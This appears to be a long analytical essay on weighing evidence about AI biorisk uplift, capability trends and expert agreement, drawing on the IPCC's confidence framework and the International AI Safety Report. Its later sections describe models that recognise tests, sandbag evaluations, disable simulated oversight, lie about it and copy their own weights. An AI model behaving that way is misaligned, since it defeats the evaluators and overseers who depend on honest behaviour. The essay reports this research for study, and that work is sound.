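Hong and colleagues ran the strongest test of practical work. They randomly assigned 77 people to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models' usual filters on dangerous biological questions were off. Over eight weeks, the participants worked without human help on tasks that resemble the stages of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group each sample came from, and the researchers had registered their main outcome in advance.

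Four people in the AI group completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the other group. The ratio of the success rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI either cutting the success rate by three quarters or more than doubling it. If two more people in the AI group had finished, that group would have had the higher success rate.

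The researchers then used a statistical model to combine the results for all five of the trial's tasks, and estimated a 1.4-fold improvement on a typical task (interval 0.74 to 2.62). They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result. But it uses much more of the data and suggests that the AI models helped a little.

AISI tested whether people without a scientific background could write instructions for laboratory work on viruses. Those with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol (interval 2.8 to 7.9) compared with those who had only the internet. The ratio of success rates is smaller than the ratio of odds. For example, if 20% of the internet group had succeeded, 54% of the AI group would have, a rate 2.7 times as high. AISI scores such protocols on a 10-point scale, where anything below five lacks an essential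 component. It checked some of these protocols in a real laboratory, but the novices only had to write instructions.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices eight sets of biology problems to solve at a computer, some of which took up to 13 hours. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (interval 2.63 to 6.87). *Novice Uplift?*, a critical commentary, puts accuracy at about 5% without AI and 17% with it. Even allowing for rounding, the second figure is less than four times the first, so the published multiple presumably comes from a statistical model. Ten participants did all the work on six of the eight sets, so the study also depends heavily on a few people.

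Pooling these three results by the formula above gives a ratio of about 3.8, with an interval from 2.7 to 5.4. Despite its apparent precision, this ratio is close to meaningless because it averages a protocol's feasibility, accuracy on written problems and success at a laboratory bench. It also gives the only laboratory trial 8% of the weight because so few of its participants finished. A random-effects model lowers the ratio to about 3.1 and widens the interval, but it still doesn't estimate anything a government would want to know.

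The studies conflict much less when their outcomes are considered separately. Zhang's and Hong's results both suggest that novices get less help from a model than it could provide. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* gives average scores on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions about laboratory problems, of 22% for expert virologists, 28% for novices with AI, and 55% to 61% for the latest models on their own. In Hong's trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

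Besides inexperience with AI, another problem was that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, according to a summary of the SecureBio and RAND analysis in Homeland Security News Wire's *A Startup Wants to Fight AI Bioweapons with AI*. A novice could lose a week to a mistake that an expert would often notice.

The two sources still disagree on whether heavier use of a model is linked to success. AISI reports that in its unpublished laboratory studies, novices could succeed at hard tasks with AI, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. Hong and colleagues found no such link on the one task where enough people succeeded to test it. Neither finding establishes the effect of heavier use, since diligent people may both ask more questions and work more carefully.

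Anthropic's findings concern different models and partly different users. A model meets Anthropic's CB-1 threshold if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and CB-2 if it could replace the rare expert talent needed to develop a new one. In June 2026, Anthropic described the uplift from Claude Sonnet 5, one of its less capable models, as limited. For the stronger Mythos 5, Anthropic applied CB-1 but not CB-2, and said the CB-2 judgement was much less clear than for earlier models. It also wrote that without safeguards the model could significantly uplift well-resourced groups. Hong's trial can't contradict that, because it tested mid-2025 models with novices.

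A structured narrative might therefore read as follows. There is good evidence that models from 2025 helped novices with written biology tasks. Any benefit to novices in the laboratory was probably modest, and an improvement of more than about 2.6-fold is unlikely. The developers of newer models think the benefit has grown, but no comparable laboratory trial of a 2026 model appears to be public. The evidence that AI helps well-resourced groups comes mostly from developers' own assessments. None of these studies tested a whole attack, and Hong and colleagues left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, so the results don't show how likely an attack is.

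### "Cannot rule out"

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices. Counting these decisions as findings that the models do help novices would be a mistake.

Suppose a company adds safeguards whenever it thinks there is at least a 10% chance that its model would help a novice make a weapon. Three companies that each put the chance at 15% would all add safeguards. A journalist could then report that all three consider their models dangerous, although each thinks its model probably isn't. Adding the safeguards can still be sensible, because unnecessary safeguards do far less harm than a biological attack.

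The wording of a rating can show whether it is a precaution or a finding. In July 2026, Anthropic wrote that it would "treat" Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities, and it used similar language when it released Claude Sonnet 5.5. About Mythos 5.1 it wrote, "we judge that the model has CB-1 capabilities", which is stronger. The difference may reflect new evidence or just different drafting, and anyone tabulating the reports should find out which before counting them all as findings.

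Thresholds can also change between reports. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry in a database that tracks company documents, records that Anthropic reworded the CB-2 threshold. The earlier text was about assisting moderately resourced teams with expert support, while the new text requires a model to be able to stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but a model could plausibly meet the first description and not the second, so "not crossed" verdicts from before and after the change do not refer to the same threshold.

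### Why reports can be wrong together

Many testers use the same benchmarks. SecureBio helped create the Virology Capabilities Test. According to TIME's *AI Bests Virus Experts, Raising Biohazard Fears*, the test's creators sent their results to the major AI companies, and Anthropic included results from the test in its system cards. Zhang and colleagues, several of whom work at SecureBio, used the test as one of their eight sets of problems. Hong and colleagues used scores on it to help choose their models. If the test exaggerates how useful a model is in practice, the error will affect all of these documents, and finding the same high score in several of them adds little evidence.

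Comparisons with experts can share a weakness too. The experts in Zhang's study had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could not consult colleagues. Novices who beat the experts' score have shown that they can do well on the test, but not that they could replace an expert who has a week and can consult lab colleagues.

Developers control most access to unreleased models. AISI acknowledges that it often can't fine-tune models (train them further for a particular task) and may therefore underestimate what they can do. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) nevertheless presents the results as an authoritative picture of what these systems "can and cannot" do. The results are good evidence of what the models can do, but a failure under restricted access is much weaker evidence that a model cannot do something.

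Funding also links testers to developers. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that a new British AI Biosecurity Lab will receive £100 million from the government and up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic. Hong's trial was funded by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by AI companies, and by Sentinel Bio. Each had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication. The funders had no authority over the trial's design or conduct, and the researchers registered the main outcome in advance, which left little room to adjust the result. Similar ties would be more worrying in a study that reported only a company's judgement.

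Unpublished tests are a particular problem in biology, because there are good reasons to keep some results secret. A company may withhold results that embarrass it, and an institute those that would help an attacker. Both practices would tend to make the public record more reassuring than the full one. Sharing results privately lets some specialists see what is missing, but an official and an academic can then disagree simply because they have read different evidence.

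### Models that recognise tests

Bengio and colleagues warn that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. If a model behaves differently when tested, this can bias every report on it in the same direction, even if the testers share no data, staff or funding.

Suppose an unsafe model behaves well only when it recognises a test, which happens 90% of the time, while a safe model always behaves well. If the unsafe model recognises each test independently, it will pass ten in a row about 35% of the time (0.9^10), so ten passes multiply the odds that the model is safe by about 2.9. But if the same clue reveals all ten tests, the unsafe model will pass all of them 90% of the time, so ten passes multiply the odds by only 1.1, and ten more reports with the same clue would not raise them further.

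Tests of dangerous abilities face a similar problem called sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability. AISI has confirmed that models can do this when told to. It also searched more than 2,700 records of its past tests for signs that models had done so unprompted. It found no model that wrote about intending to underperform, although a few noticed they were being tested and acted differently. This is reassuring, but AISI acknowledges that the search could have missed sandbagging that the models didn't write about.

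Long trials with human users may be less prone to this bias, because a novice asking why her cells have died looks much like an ordinary customer, while a list of multiple-choice questions about viruses is easy to recognise as a test. When benchmarks and trials with people agree, they therefore provide stronger evidence than the same number of results from benchmarks alone.

### Reporting standards

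Readers can only make these comparisons if reports include the necessary details. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) proposes a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, because many reports don't give third parties enough information to confirm that a test was sound. The standard has 28 criteria in six categories and includes examples of good reporting. Developers can use it as a checklist, and outsiders can use it to judge existing reports. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* compares three major system cards from spring 2025 with the standard, which the cards' writers could not have known about.

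A standard like this helps most with the second and third steps of the procedure. If every report gives the exact model version and the source of its questions, duplicates are easy to spot. But a company could still meet the standard by fully reporting a poor test.

The first version of STREAM is also limited to benchmarks, while the most important judgements increasingly depend on people. MCNAIR's independent review of Anthropic's CB-2 decision on Mythos 5.1 found that the decision rested mostly on red-teaming, in which people try to get dangerous help from a model. The model had failed to give the testers the strategic judgement, expert ideas and reliable technical guidance they would need. Such a conclusion depends on who the testers were, how long they tried, and what they would have counted as success.

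Medical researchers have a reporting standard for randomised trials, called CONSORT, which Hong and colleagues followed. No standard for reporting the red-teaming of AI models is as well established. Some details would be dangerous to publish, but a company could still disclose the number of testers, their qualifications and how many hours they worked. An institute that had seen the withheld details could publicly confirm that they were adequate.

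Even good reports go out of date quickly. METR's post notes that four leading models were released while the trial was running, and proposes large trials about twice a year to check whether benchmarks still predict what people can do. Each would cost about $2 million, judging by the $1.9 million cost of Hong's trial. The proposal relies on companies being able to tighten safeguards after release if a trial finds a problem, which they can't do once anyone can download the model.

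### When concurring reports show expert agreement

Evaluation reports that reach the same conclusion show agreement among their authors if those authors made the same claim, chose their methods separately, and were free to publish a different answer. Inferring agreement among experts in general also requires assuming that other experts have seen the evidence and find it convincing. This assumption is reasonable for a simple, public and repeatable result, but much less reasonable for a judgement based on confidential tests.

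The claim that leading models outperform PhD-level biologists on difficult written questions comes fairly close to meeting these conditions. AISI wrote its own private questions and recruited its own experts for comparison, while a different group of researchers created the Virology Capabilities Test. Models outscored the experts on both tests. A flaw in one set of questions would not explain the other result, but both tests measure answers to questions, not laboratory work.

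Three or four Anthropic system cards that apply CB-1 to successive models mostly show that one company has kept using a similar procedure and that its models have not become weaker. Counting each card as a separate expert opinion would mean counting the same staff several times.

Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* found in February 2026 that informed people still disagreed about how much AI raises the risk of a biological attack. The evaluation reports can't settle this, because their tests stop well before an attack.

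Experts can also agree because they have all read results from the same kind of test. Before the results of Hong's trial were known, subject-matter experts and skilled forecasters predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. In fact, 6.6% and 5.2% did. The trial was too small to show that the predicted ratio between the groups was wrong, since that ratio was 2.25 and the confidence interval reaches 2.62. But the predictions greatly overestimated how many novices would succeed, especially with AI. According to METR's post, the result surprised most of the experts, and some lowered their estimates of the risk. Most of the public evidence until then had come from written tests, so a survey of these experts before the trial would have measured their agreement accurately but been a poor guide to what happens in a laboratory.

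## The traceable account: documenting evidence and agreement

When sources conflict, readers need to know how a panel reached its conclusion from them. Since 2010, the IPCC, the United Nations body that assesses climate research, has asked its authors to explain this for every key finding in what it calls a traceable account. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) defines this as a description in the chapter text of how the authors judged the evidence and agreement behind a finding. Authors can also describe their standards of evidence, their assumptions, and how they reconciled conflicting results.

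The IPCC adopted the requirement after embarrassing errors in its 2007 report. According to Future Earth's *Medium confusion* (2014), one error was giving 2035 instead of 2350 as the date when Himalayan glaciers might disappear. In 2010 the InterAcademy Council, an association of science academies, reviewed the IPCC's procedures and recommended that lead authors provide a traceable account of how they arrived at their ratings. The IPCC's *Comparison of AR4 and AR5 Approaches* (2010) explains how the new guidance addressed this recommendation.

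### Rating a finding

Authors first rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, based on its type, amount, quality and consistency. Evidence is generally most robust when there are several independent, high-quality lines of it that agree. Authors then rate the degree of agreement as low, medium or high. The two ratings form a three-by-three grid. Where authors can justify it, they then choose a confidence level, from very low to very high. The table shows what they should report for each combination, according to the guidance.

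| | Limited evidence | Medium evidence | Robust evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **High agreement** | Confidence if possible, otherwise the two ratings | Confidence if possible, otherwise the two ratings | Confidence or a quantified measure |
| **Medium agreement** | No explicit rule | No explicit rule | Confidence if possible, otherwise the two ratings |
| **Low agreement** | The two ratings only | No explicit rule | Confidence if possible, otherwise the two ratings |

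(Where the table has "confidence if possible", authors may also quantify the uncertainty instead.)

Confidence generally increases with evidence and agreement, but two teams could rate the same finding "medium evidence, high agreement" and still choose different confidence levels. This flexibility is the main reason a written account is necessary. From "high confidence" alone, a reader can't tell whether a team relied on two excellent experiments or on forty mediocre ones that happened to agree.

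A confidence level is not a probability. The 2005 guidance attached numbers to the levels, but the 2010 guidance removed them after the InterAcademy Council objected to giving subjective probabilities to ill-defined outcomes. Under the 2010 guidance, authors should present findings with low or very low confidence only on subjects of major concern, and should explain why they are including them. When the evidence is overwhelming, they can state a finding as fact without a rating.

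### Agreement among sources or among experts?

The 2005 guidance defined agreement as the level of concurrence in the literature on a particular finding. Mastrandrea and colleagues did not repeat the definition, and people have since described the rating in different ways. Jessica O'Reilly, an anthropologist who wrote the chapter on uncertainty in De Pryck and Hulme's *Processes* (2022), describes it as expert agreement about the evidence. IPCC (2026) slides for a workshop on assessment methods still refer to agreement "in the literature".

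A degree of agreement is the authors' judgement of how far the sources concur, not the share of experts who accept the finding. Authors don't poll the field to produce it, so they can correctly rate agreement as high even if many specialists privately doubt the finding.

Assessors can't rate agreement just by counting papers. Suppose 30 papers report that a crop's yield falls in hot years and three report no change. A count would give 91% agreement. But if the 30 papers all analysed the same harvest records and the three came from separate field trials, assessors could reasonably rate agreement as medium or even low. They would need to explain this in the traceable account, because a reader who only counted papers would think the rating was a mistake.

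### Likelihood terms

Authors use likelihood terms only for quantified findings. The probability can come from statistical analysis, models or a formal survey of experts' estimates.

| Term | Probability of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

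The ranges overlap, so an outcome that is virtually certain is also likely. Authors may add a few terms from the 2007 report, such as "extremely likely" for 95–100%. If they have enough information, they should give the numbers instead of a term.

Likelihood and confidence are easy to confuse. Someone who has tossed a coin 10,000 times and seen about 5,000 heads can say with very high confidence that heads is about as likely as not. But if they have just picked up a bent coin, they should not say "about as likely as not" to mean that they have no idea. The guidance explicitly forbids this, and directs authors who lack knowledge to report their ratings of evidence and agreement instead.

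How precise a statement should be depends on what the authors know. If they can't tell whether a quantity will rise or fall, they report only the ratings for evidence and agreement and explain what the answer depends on. If they know the direction or the order of magnitude, they assign confidence when possible. If they can give a range, they also assign a likelihood when possible. If they can give a well-founded probability or a full distribution, they don't need to mention confidence, which should already be high or very high.

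Authors should also rate a finding separately from any other finding it depends on. If a glacier is likely to retreat, and a retreat would be likely to flood the valley below, the probability of both could be as low as 0.66 × 0.66, or about 44%. A summary that called the flood "likely" would be wrong, even though each step is likely on its own.

### How authors, governments and readers use the scales

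Janzwood (2020) notes in *Confident, likely, or both?* that the IPCC had not changed the framework since 2010, despite criticism that authors applied it inconsistently and that the distinctions between its three scales (evidence and agreement, confidence, and likelihood) remained unclear.

IPCC authors' accounts support this criticism. Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2022), in *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports*, surveyed IPCC authors from different disciplines about how they interpreted the terms. Physical scientists knew the guidance better than the others and followed it more often. Respondents' confidence rose more with their view of the evidence than with their view of the agreement, so a high confidence level may be a poor guide to whether the sources agree. Respondents gave a likelihood term a wider range of probabilities when it appeared with "medium confidence"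 than with "high confidence". This reading is sensible, but it differs from the official scale, on which "likely" means 66–100% at any confidence level.

Governments use the scales too, because they approve the summary for policymakers sentence by sentence. O'Reilly describes the session in summer 2021 where they approved the summary on physical science. The Saudi delegation repeatedly objected to wording that didn't come from the scales. For example, it preferred "main" to "dominant" in one sentence, partly because "dominant" was not calibrated language. German delegates, by contrast, asked why well-established findings carried a rating at all. The authors justified one such rating, that the land was "virtually certain" to continue warming more than the ocean, by explaining that natural variability could temporarily mask this.

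O'Reilly considers some of these interventions a cynical way to slow the proceedings. Janzwood found that authors anticipate the objections and may leave a finding out of the summary to avoid a fight, although one author he interviewed called having to think about confidence levels at this stage a "reality check". A finding's absence from an IPCC summary is therefore poor evidence that the authors disagreed about it.

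Readers cannot always tell which claims a confidence rating covers. One sentence in the 2014 summary concerns tipping points, the thresholds beyond which the climate changes abruptly and irreversibly. It makes two claims: that the exact thresholds remain uncertain, and that the risk of crossing several of them increases with temperature. The sentence ends with "medium confidence", and Jon Turney, writing for Future Earth, could not tell whether this applied to both claims or only to the second. The simplest fix is to give each claim its own sentence and rating.

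Most people will only ever see the words in brackets, because the full report, where a confused reader could look up the traceable account, is so long. According to *The role of artificial intelligence in climate change scientific assessments* (Al Khourdajie, 2025), two of the main reports in the last cycle exceeded 2,000 pages and another exceeded 3,000.

### West Antarctic ice in the 2007 report

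In its 2007 report, the IPCC projected that sea level would rise by 18 to 59 cm by the 2090s. It noted that this range excluded any rapid future change in how fast the ice sheets of Greenland and Antarctica flow into the sea, but the range was much easier to quote than the caveat. Observations suggested such changes were possible, but the models of the time could not reproduce them, and the IPCC had no agreed estimate to add.

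*The Limits of Consensus* (2007), by Michael Oppenheimer and colleagues, argued that the IPCC's emphasis on consensus had drawn attention to expected outcomes and away from more extreme ones, including a large contribution to sea-level rise from West Antarctica. Because the IPCC printed only what its authors could jointly support, its projected range looked more certain than their knowledge of the ice justified.

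Suppose five authors privately think that faster ice flow would add 0, 5, 10, 30 and 80 cm to sea level. They can't agree on a figure, so they publish a range that leaves out the effect. Anyone who takes the range at face value is in effect assuming 0 cm, which four of the five authors think is too low. As O'Reilly points out, a levee built for the middle of a sea-level range is very different from one built for the top.

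Assessors of the West Antarctic ice sheet could perhaps have done more with what they had. *Characterizing uncertainty in expert assessments* (2011) compares their work with assessments of ozone depletion, where experts also lacked viable models but developed new ways to combine information about highly uncertain outcomes. It finds little comparable progress on the ice sheet and concludes that assessments need better ways to represent disagreements among their own authors.

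The 2010 guidance responds to both problems. It encourages authors to describe the tails of a distribution, the unlikely outcomes at either end, because these can matter most to someone managing a risk. It also warns that groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it, and that people stay too close to earlier estimates. It therefore suggests that each author write down an individual assessment of the uncertainty before the group discusses it. In the example, the 80 cm estimate would then be recorded before the discussion could persuade its author to drop it.

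This is good advice, but the guidance presents it as only one possible approach and doesn't call for publishing the individual assessments. A reader of the finished report can't tell whether the authors followed the advice, or how much they disagreed at the start.

### The current cycle and systematic reviews

The IPCC used the same framework for its sixth assessment, published from 2021. The 2010 guidance still appears to apply to the seventh, which is under way. *Background material* (Skea, Pichs Madruga et al., 2026), a paper for the February 2026 workshop on assessment methods, cites the guidance as the basis for confidence statements. The IPCC has not endorsed that paper, but no replacement for the guidance seems to have appeared. Any replacement would come after authors had started work, because the IPCC agreed the 2026 workplan for the assessment's three main reports in October 2025.

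The climate literature has grown a great deal since 2010. Skea and colleagues estimate that it doubles every five to six years, and that each year now brings about as many new studies as the first four IPCC assessments covered in total. Al Khourdajie reports that the share of indexed climate literature cited by the IPCC fell from 60% in the first assessment to around 15% in the sixth. He acknowledges that authors may simply be choosing the better papers. But when they rate agreement "in the literature" after reading a small part of it, the rating depends on how they chose that part, and a traditional literature review usually doesn't record how they chose it.

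In *Operationalising the IPCC uncertainty guidance for climate policy evaluation*, Miersch, Lamb and colleagues (2026) propose basing the ratings on systematic reviews, which search for and select studies under a protocol fixed in advance. Their proposal covers quantitative studies of what climate policies have achieved. They argue that confidence statements now often reflect expert judgement rather than a process others could replicate, and they offer intermediate steps for subjects not yet covered by a systematic review. Mastrandrea, the lead author of the 2010 guidance, is a co-author, so the proposal is more an attempt to improve the framework than to reject it.

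Medical researchers have a more detailed scheme called GRADE, which Skea and colleagues describe as complementary to the IPCC's. Assessors typically check a body of evidence for five weaknesses: bias within the studies, inconsistent results, evidence that addresses the question only indirectly, imprecise estimates, and studies missing because they were never published. A rating of "medium evidence" is much more informative if assessors specify in the account which of these weaknesses lowered it.

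Systematic reviews would help less in AI, at least for claims about the newest models. There may be only two or three relevant studies, and a review that takes a year would describe models that few people still use. But GRADE's five questions take little effort to ask, and they apply to a single evaluation report as well as to a hundred trials.

AI could speed up the reviews, but Skea and colleagues argue that it cannot assign confidence or likelihood ratings. They cite research in which general-purpose language models tended to be overconfident. Later models may well be less overconfident, but a confidence level would still be a judgement that named authors have to defend when reviewers and governments challenge it.

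### An AI example

"The length of tasks AI agents can complete doubles every few months" is one of the most widely repeated claims about AI progress. It comes mainly from METR, the non-profit that also tested Claude Mythos 5. METR finds out how long skilled people need for a set of tasks, mostly in software, and tests which of the tasks each AI model can complete. It then fits a curve of roughly this form:

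p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here, t is the time a skilled person needs for a task, p(t) is the model's chance of success, and β describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half, so h is called the 50% time horizon. A horizon of 12 hours means the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person 12 hours. It doesn't mean the model can work alone for 12 hours, or that anyone could rely on the result.

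| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Tested March 2026 | At least 16 hours |

The doubling time between two models is the time between their releases divided by log₂(h₂/h₁), where h₁ and h₂ are the horizons of the earlier and later models. From GPT-4 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the horizon doubled about 4.1 times in 23 months, or once every 5.6 months. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5, it doubled 2.4 times in nine months, or once every 3.7 months.

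METR's own estimates use more models and depend heavily on the starting date. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the doubling time at about 196 days for the whole series since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. "Every few months" covers all three, but in one year a horizon grows 3.6-fold if it doubles every 196 days and 17-fold if it doubles every 89 days.

In March 2026, METR corrected its model, which lowered its horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20%. The first four values in the table predate this correction, but its effect on the trend is probably small. Two years at 89 days per doubling is about 8.2 doublings. Cutting the final value by 20% would remove about a third of a doubling and lengthen the doubling time to roughly 93 days.

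Three later estimates are close to four months. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (AISI, May 2026) gave 4.2 months for METR's 80% horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds four times out of five. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, by the forecasters Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, gave 4 to 4.5 months, and *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, June 2026) gave "roughly every four months".

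These are weaker confirmation than they seem, because they appear to rest largely on METR's measurements. Using the 80% horizon instead of the 50% horizon adds little, because both double at about the same rate if β stays about the same from one model to the next. Under the formula above, the 80% horizon is h × 0.25^(1/β), which is a quarter of the 50% horizon when β = 1.

The newest models are harder to measure. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, presumably because too few of them are long enough to show where the best models start to fail. In June 2026 it published three values for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol instead of one, and said the figures were not robust. Choosing whichever of the three fits the trend would be a clear mistake.

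AISI also runs a separate series on cyber tasks and, in the same May 2026 publication, found recent results above the earlier trend. This is the most independent check available because the tasks and testers are different, but it covers only one kind of work and probably many of the same models.

### The account in full

The original sentence contains at least three claims, and they deserve different ratings. A traceable account of them might read as follows.

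Between 2023 and early 2026, the length of software tasks that leading AI models complete half the time, measured by how long the tasks take skilled people, grew many times over (*medium evidence, high agreement; high confidence*). The evidence is one long series from METR, supported by AISI's separate series on cyber tasks, which also shows rapid growth. We did not rate the evidence as robust because METR's tasks may not represent ordinary work and most other estimates reuse METR's data. Since 2024, this length has doubled about every three to five months (*medium evidence, medium agreement; medium confidence*). METR's estimate is 89 days, before a correction that probably lengthens it slightly. Later estimates are near four months, but we count them with METR's as a single line of evidence. Starting in 2019 instead gives about six and a half months. We give no likelihood because the statistical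 error of the fit does not cover the choice of tasks or starting date. We assign no confidence level to the claim that the doubling has continued at this rate since spring 2026 (*limited evidence, low agreement*). METR's tasks can't reliably measure lengths above 16 hours, and we left out its three values for GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR does not consider robust. AISI's cyber results suggest that progress may have been faster than before. Our range of three to five months therefore excludes the most capable models, and the current rate could lie outside it in either direction.

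The last sentence is there because of the ice sheets. Like the 2007 report, the account leaves out values that nobody can measure well, but it includes a note about the omission next to the range those values would have changed.

Members of a real panel would each write down their ratings before any discussion, and the panel would include the spread of ratings in the account. If four members chose medium confidence for claim 2 and one chose low because she distrusts the human timings, her reason would be more useful to readers than the vote count.

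Someone who disagrees with the account can now say where. A critic who thinks software tasks are a poor guide to office work will accept all three claims as worded but object to how people use them. One who thinks 2024 is a convenient starting date will dispute claim 2 but not claim 1. Neither objection would be easy to make against the statement "experts agree that AI capabilities are doubling every few months". The account doesn't support that statement, because its agreement ratings describe a handful of measurements and nobody has asked the experts whether they agree.

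## How international panels on AI reach and record agreement

Two international panels now assess the evidence on AI for governments. One produces the International AI Safety Report, and the other belongs to the United Nations. People cite both as proof that experts agree, so it matters how each panel settles its wording and what it reports about members who disagreed. A third group, which meets in Singapore, records agreement on what researchers should study.

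### Who writes the International AI Safety Report

Governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, in England, supported creating a shared evidence base on advanced AI. The British government commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and Turing Award winner, to chair the work. An interim report came out in May 2024, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. The second edition is narrower than the first. It covers only "emerging risks", which arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, and leaves out subjects such as bias, privacy and copyright.

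The Chair appoints the writers and a group of senior advisers. The 2026 edition had more than 30 writers. Governments and international organisations nominate the members of a separate Expert Advisory Panel. The 2026 edition lists China among the nominating countries but not the United States, which had a nominee in 2025.

Bengio and colleagues describe two rounds of review. Outside specialists comment on early drafts, and then the advisory panel, the senior advisers, and reviewers from industry and civil society comment on a consolidated draft. The industry reviewers in 2026 included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The writers incorporate comments "where appropriate", so a company's name on the list of reviewers shows only that it had a chance to object.

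The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), a short statement of principles and procedures, sets the rules for settling disputes. The report it governs must state clearly where expert consensus exists and acknowledge where and why experts disagree. The Chair and the secretariat first try to reach consensus among the members of the advisory panel. If they can't, the Chair decides, and he has the final say on the report's wording, scope and choice of writers. The panel members then receive a near-final version, and any who still disagree can have their views noted in a footnote or an appendix.

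The government wrote these rules for the first report and planned to review them before any later reports. Its web page on the advisory panel, last updated in July 2025, still presented them while the second edition was being prepared, so they probably applied to that edition too.

Only members of the advisory panel have a right to record an objection in a footnote. That right doesn't extend to the writers or senior advisers, who include many of the best-known researchers. A senior adviser who objected to a sentence could argue with the Chair or withdraw.

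A lack of dissenting footnotes is weak evidence that nobody on the panel objected. Suppose five members privately disagree with a section, and each independently has a 10% chance of recording it in a footnote. There is then a 59% chance (0.9^5) that no footnote appears. A panel whose members all agreed would have none, so the lack of footnotes multiplies the odds of full agreement, relative to five dissenters, by only about 1.7.

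### What the disclaimer means

According to its disclaimer, the 2026 edition "does not necessarily represent" the views of the Chair, any individual writer or adviser, or the governments that supported it. A reader therefore can't infer that a contributor believes a particular sentence. This applies even to Bengio, although he has ultimate responsibility for the text.

The contributors' involvement is still some evidence about their views. The writers jointly had full discretion over the content, and some of the more than 100 people involved would probably have objected to a plainly false statement. The text is therefore a decent guide to what most of them could tolerate, but people can tolerate a sentence they don't believe. A newspaper could accurately write that a report by more than 100 experts found that current AI systems can't escape human control. Writing that more than 100 experts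 agree on this would go beyond the evidence, even if they did agree.

The disclaimer allows a civil servant, or a researcher who considers the risks exaggerated, to contribute without appearing to endorse the whole text, which makes it easier to recruit people with different views.

The first edition, Bengio's *International AI Safety Report* (2025), carried a disclaimer that it "does not represent" the views of the Chair or any individual contributor. Taken literally, this means that the Chair, who decided the wording, disagreed with the report. Adding "necessarily" in 2026 made the disclaimer more accurate, but readers still can't tell which claims the Chair or any contributor believes.

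The two editions also describe the contributors' disagreements differently. In 2025, the contributors wrote that they "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major", and in 2026 that they "differ on some points". Their views may have converged, the narrower scope may have removed some disputes, or an editor may have preferred a shorter sentence. Neither statement specifies what they disagree about.

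The 2025 edition has one good example of how to record an individual judgement. OpenAI announced early results for its o3 model after the writing period had ended, and Bengio discussed them in a separate "Chair's note". He admitted that he was among the experts who had thought one of the results was out of reach, and he told readers to bear the new capabilities in mind when they read the risk assessments. The note's title makes it clear that this is his view and not that of all 96 contributors.

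### Following a finding to its sources

The executive summary of the 2026 edition states that current AI systems lack the capabilities to cause a loss of control, a scenario in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people have no clear way to regain it. The section supporting this finding covers three kinds of ability.

The first ability is undermining oversight. When researchers at Apollo Research told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", some models disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about what they had done. On long autonomous work, Bengio and colleagues cite several benchmarks on which AI agents failed at longer tasks and lost track of their progress, but they also cite METR's series on time horizons, which shows rapid growth. The last ability is persistence, or continuing to run when people try to shut the system down. AISI found that models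 couldn't reliably complete key steps in copying themselves, such as passing the identity checks needed to rent cloud computers. In Apollo's study, however, the testers presented some files to a model as its own weights, and the model copied them to a new server.

Each of these statements has a numbered citation, so readers can find the tests quickly. Most of the sources are preprints or test reports. An asterisk marks any source that an AI company published or whose authors mostly work for one. Only 5 of the 64 references that first appear in this section have an asterisk, but the section also cites company documents introduced earlier, including system cards from Anthropic and OpenAI.

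The conclusion has no citation. The writers explain that a loss of control would require a system to combine several abilities over long periods in the real world, which they judge to be beyond current systems. That is a reasonable inference from the tests, but the section cites no test of these abilities in combination. It also doesn't rate the strength of the evidence or the degree of agreement, as the IPCC's grid would require.

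Readers can therefore trace only part of the reasoning. They can check each test, and the section includes a useful list of evidence gaps, but they have to work out for themselves how the tests led to the conclusion. This makes it hard to tell when the conclusion is out of date. The section's chart on self-copying shows results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, but time horizons in METR's series have grown more than tenfold since Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If the section had specified which results would change the conclusion, readers could check whether later models had produced them.

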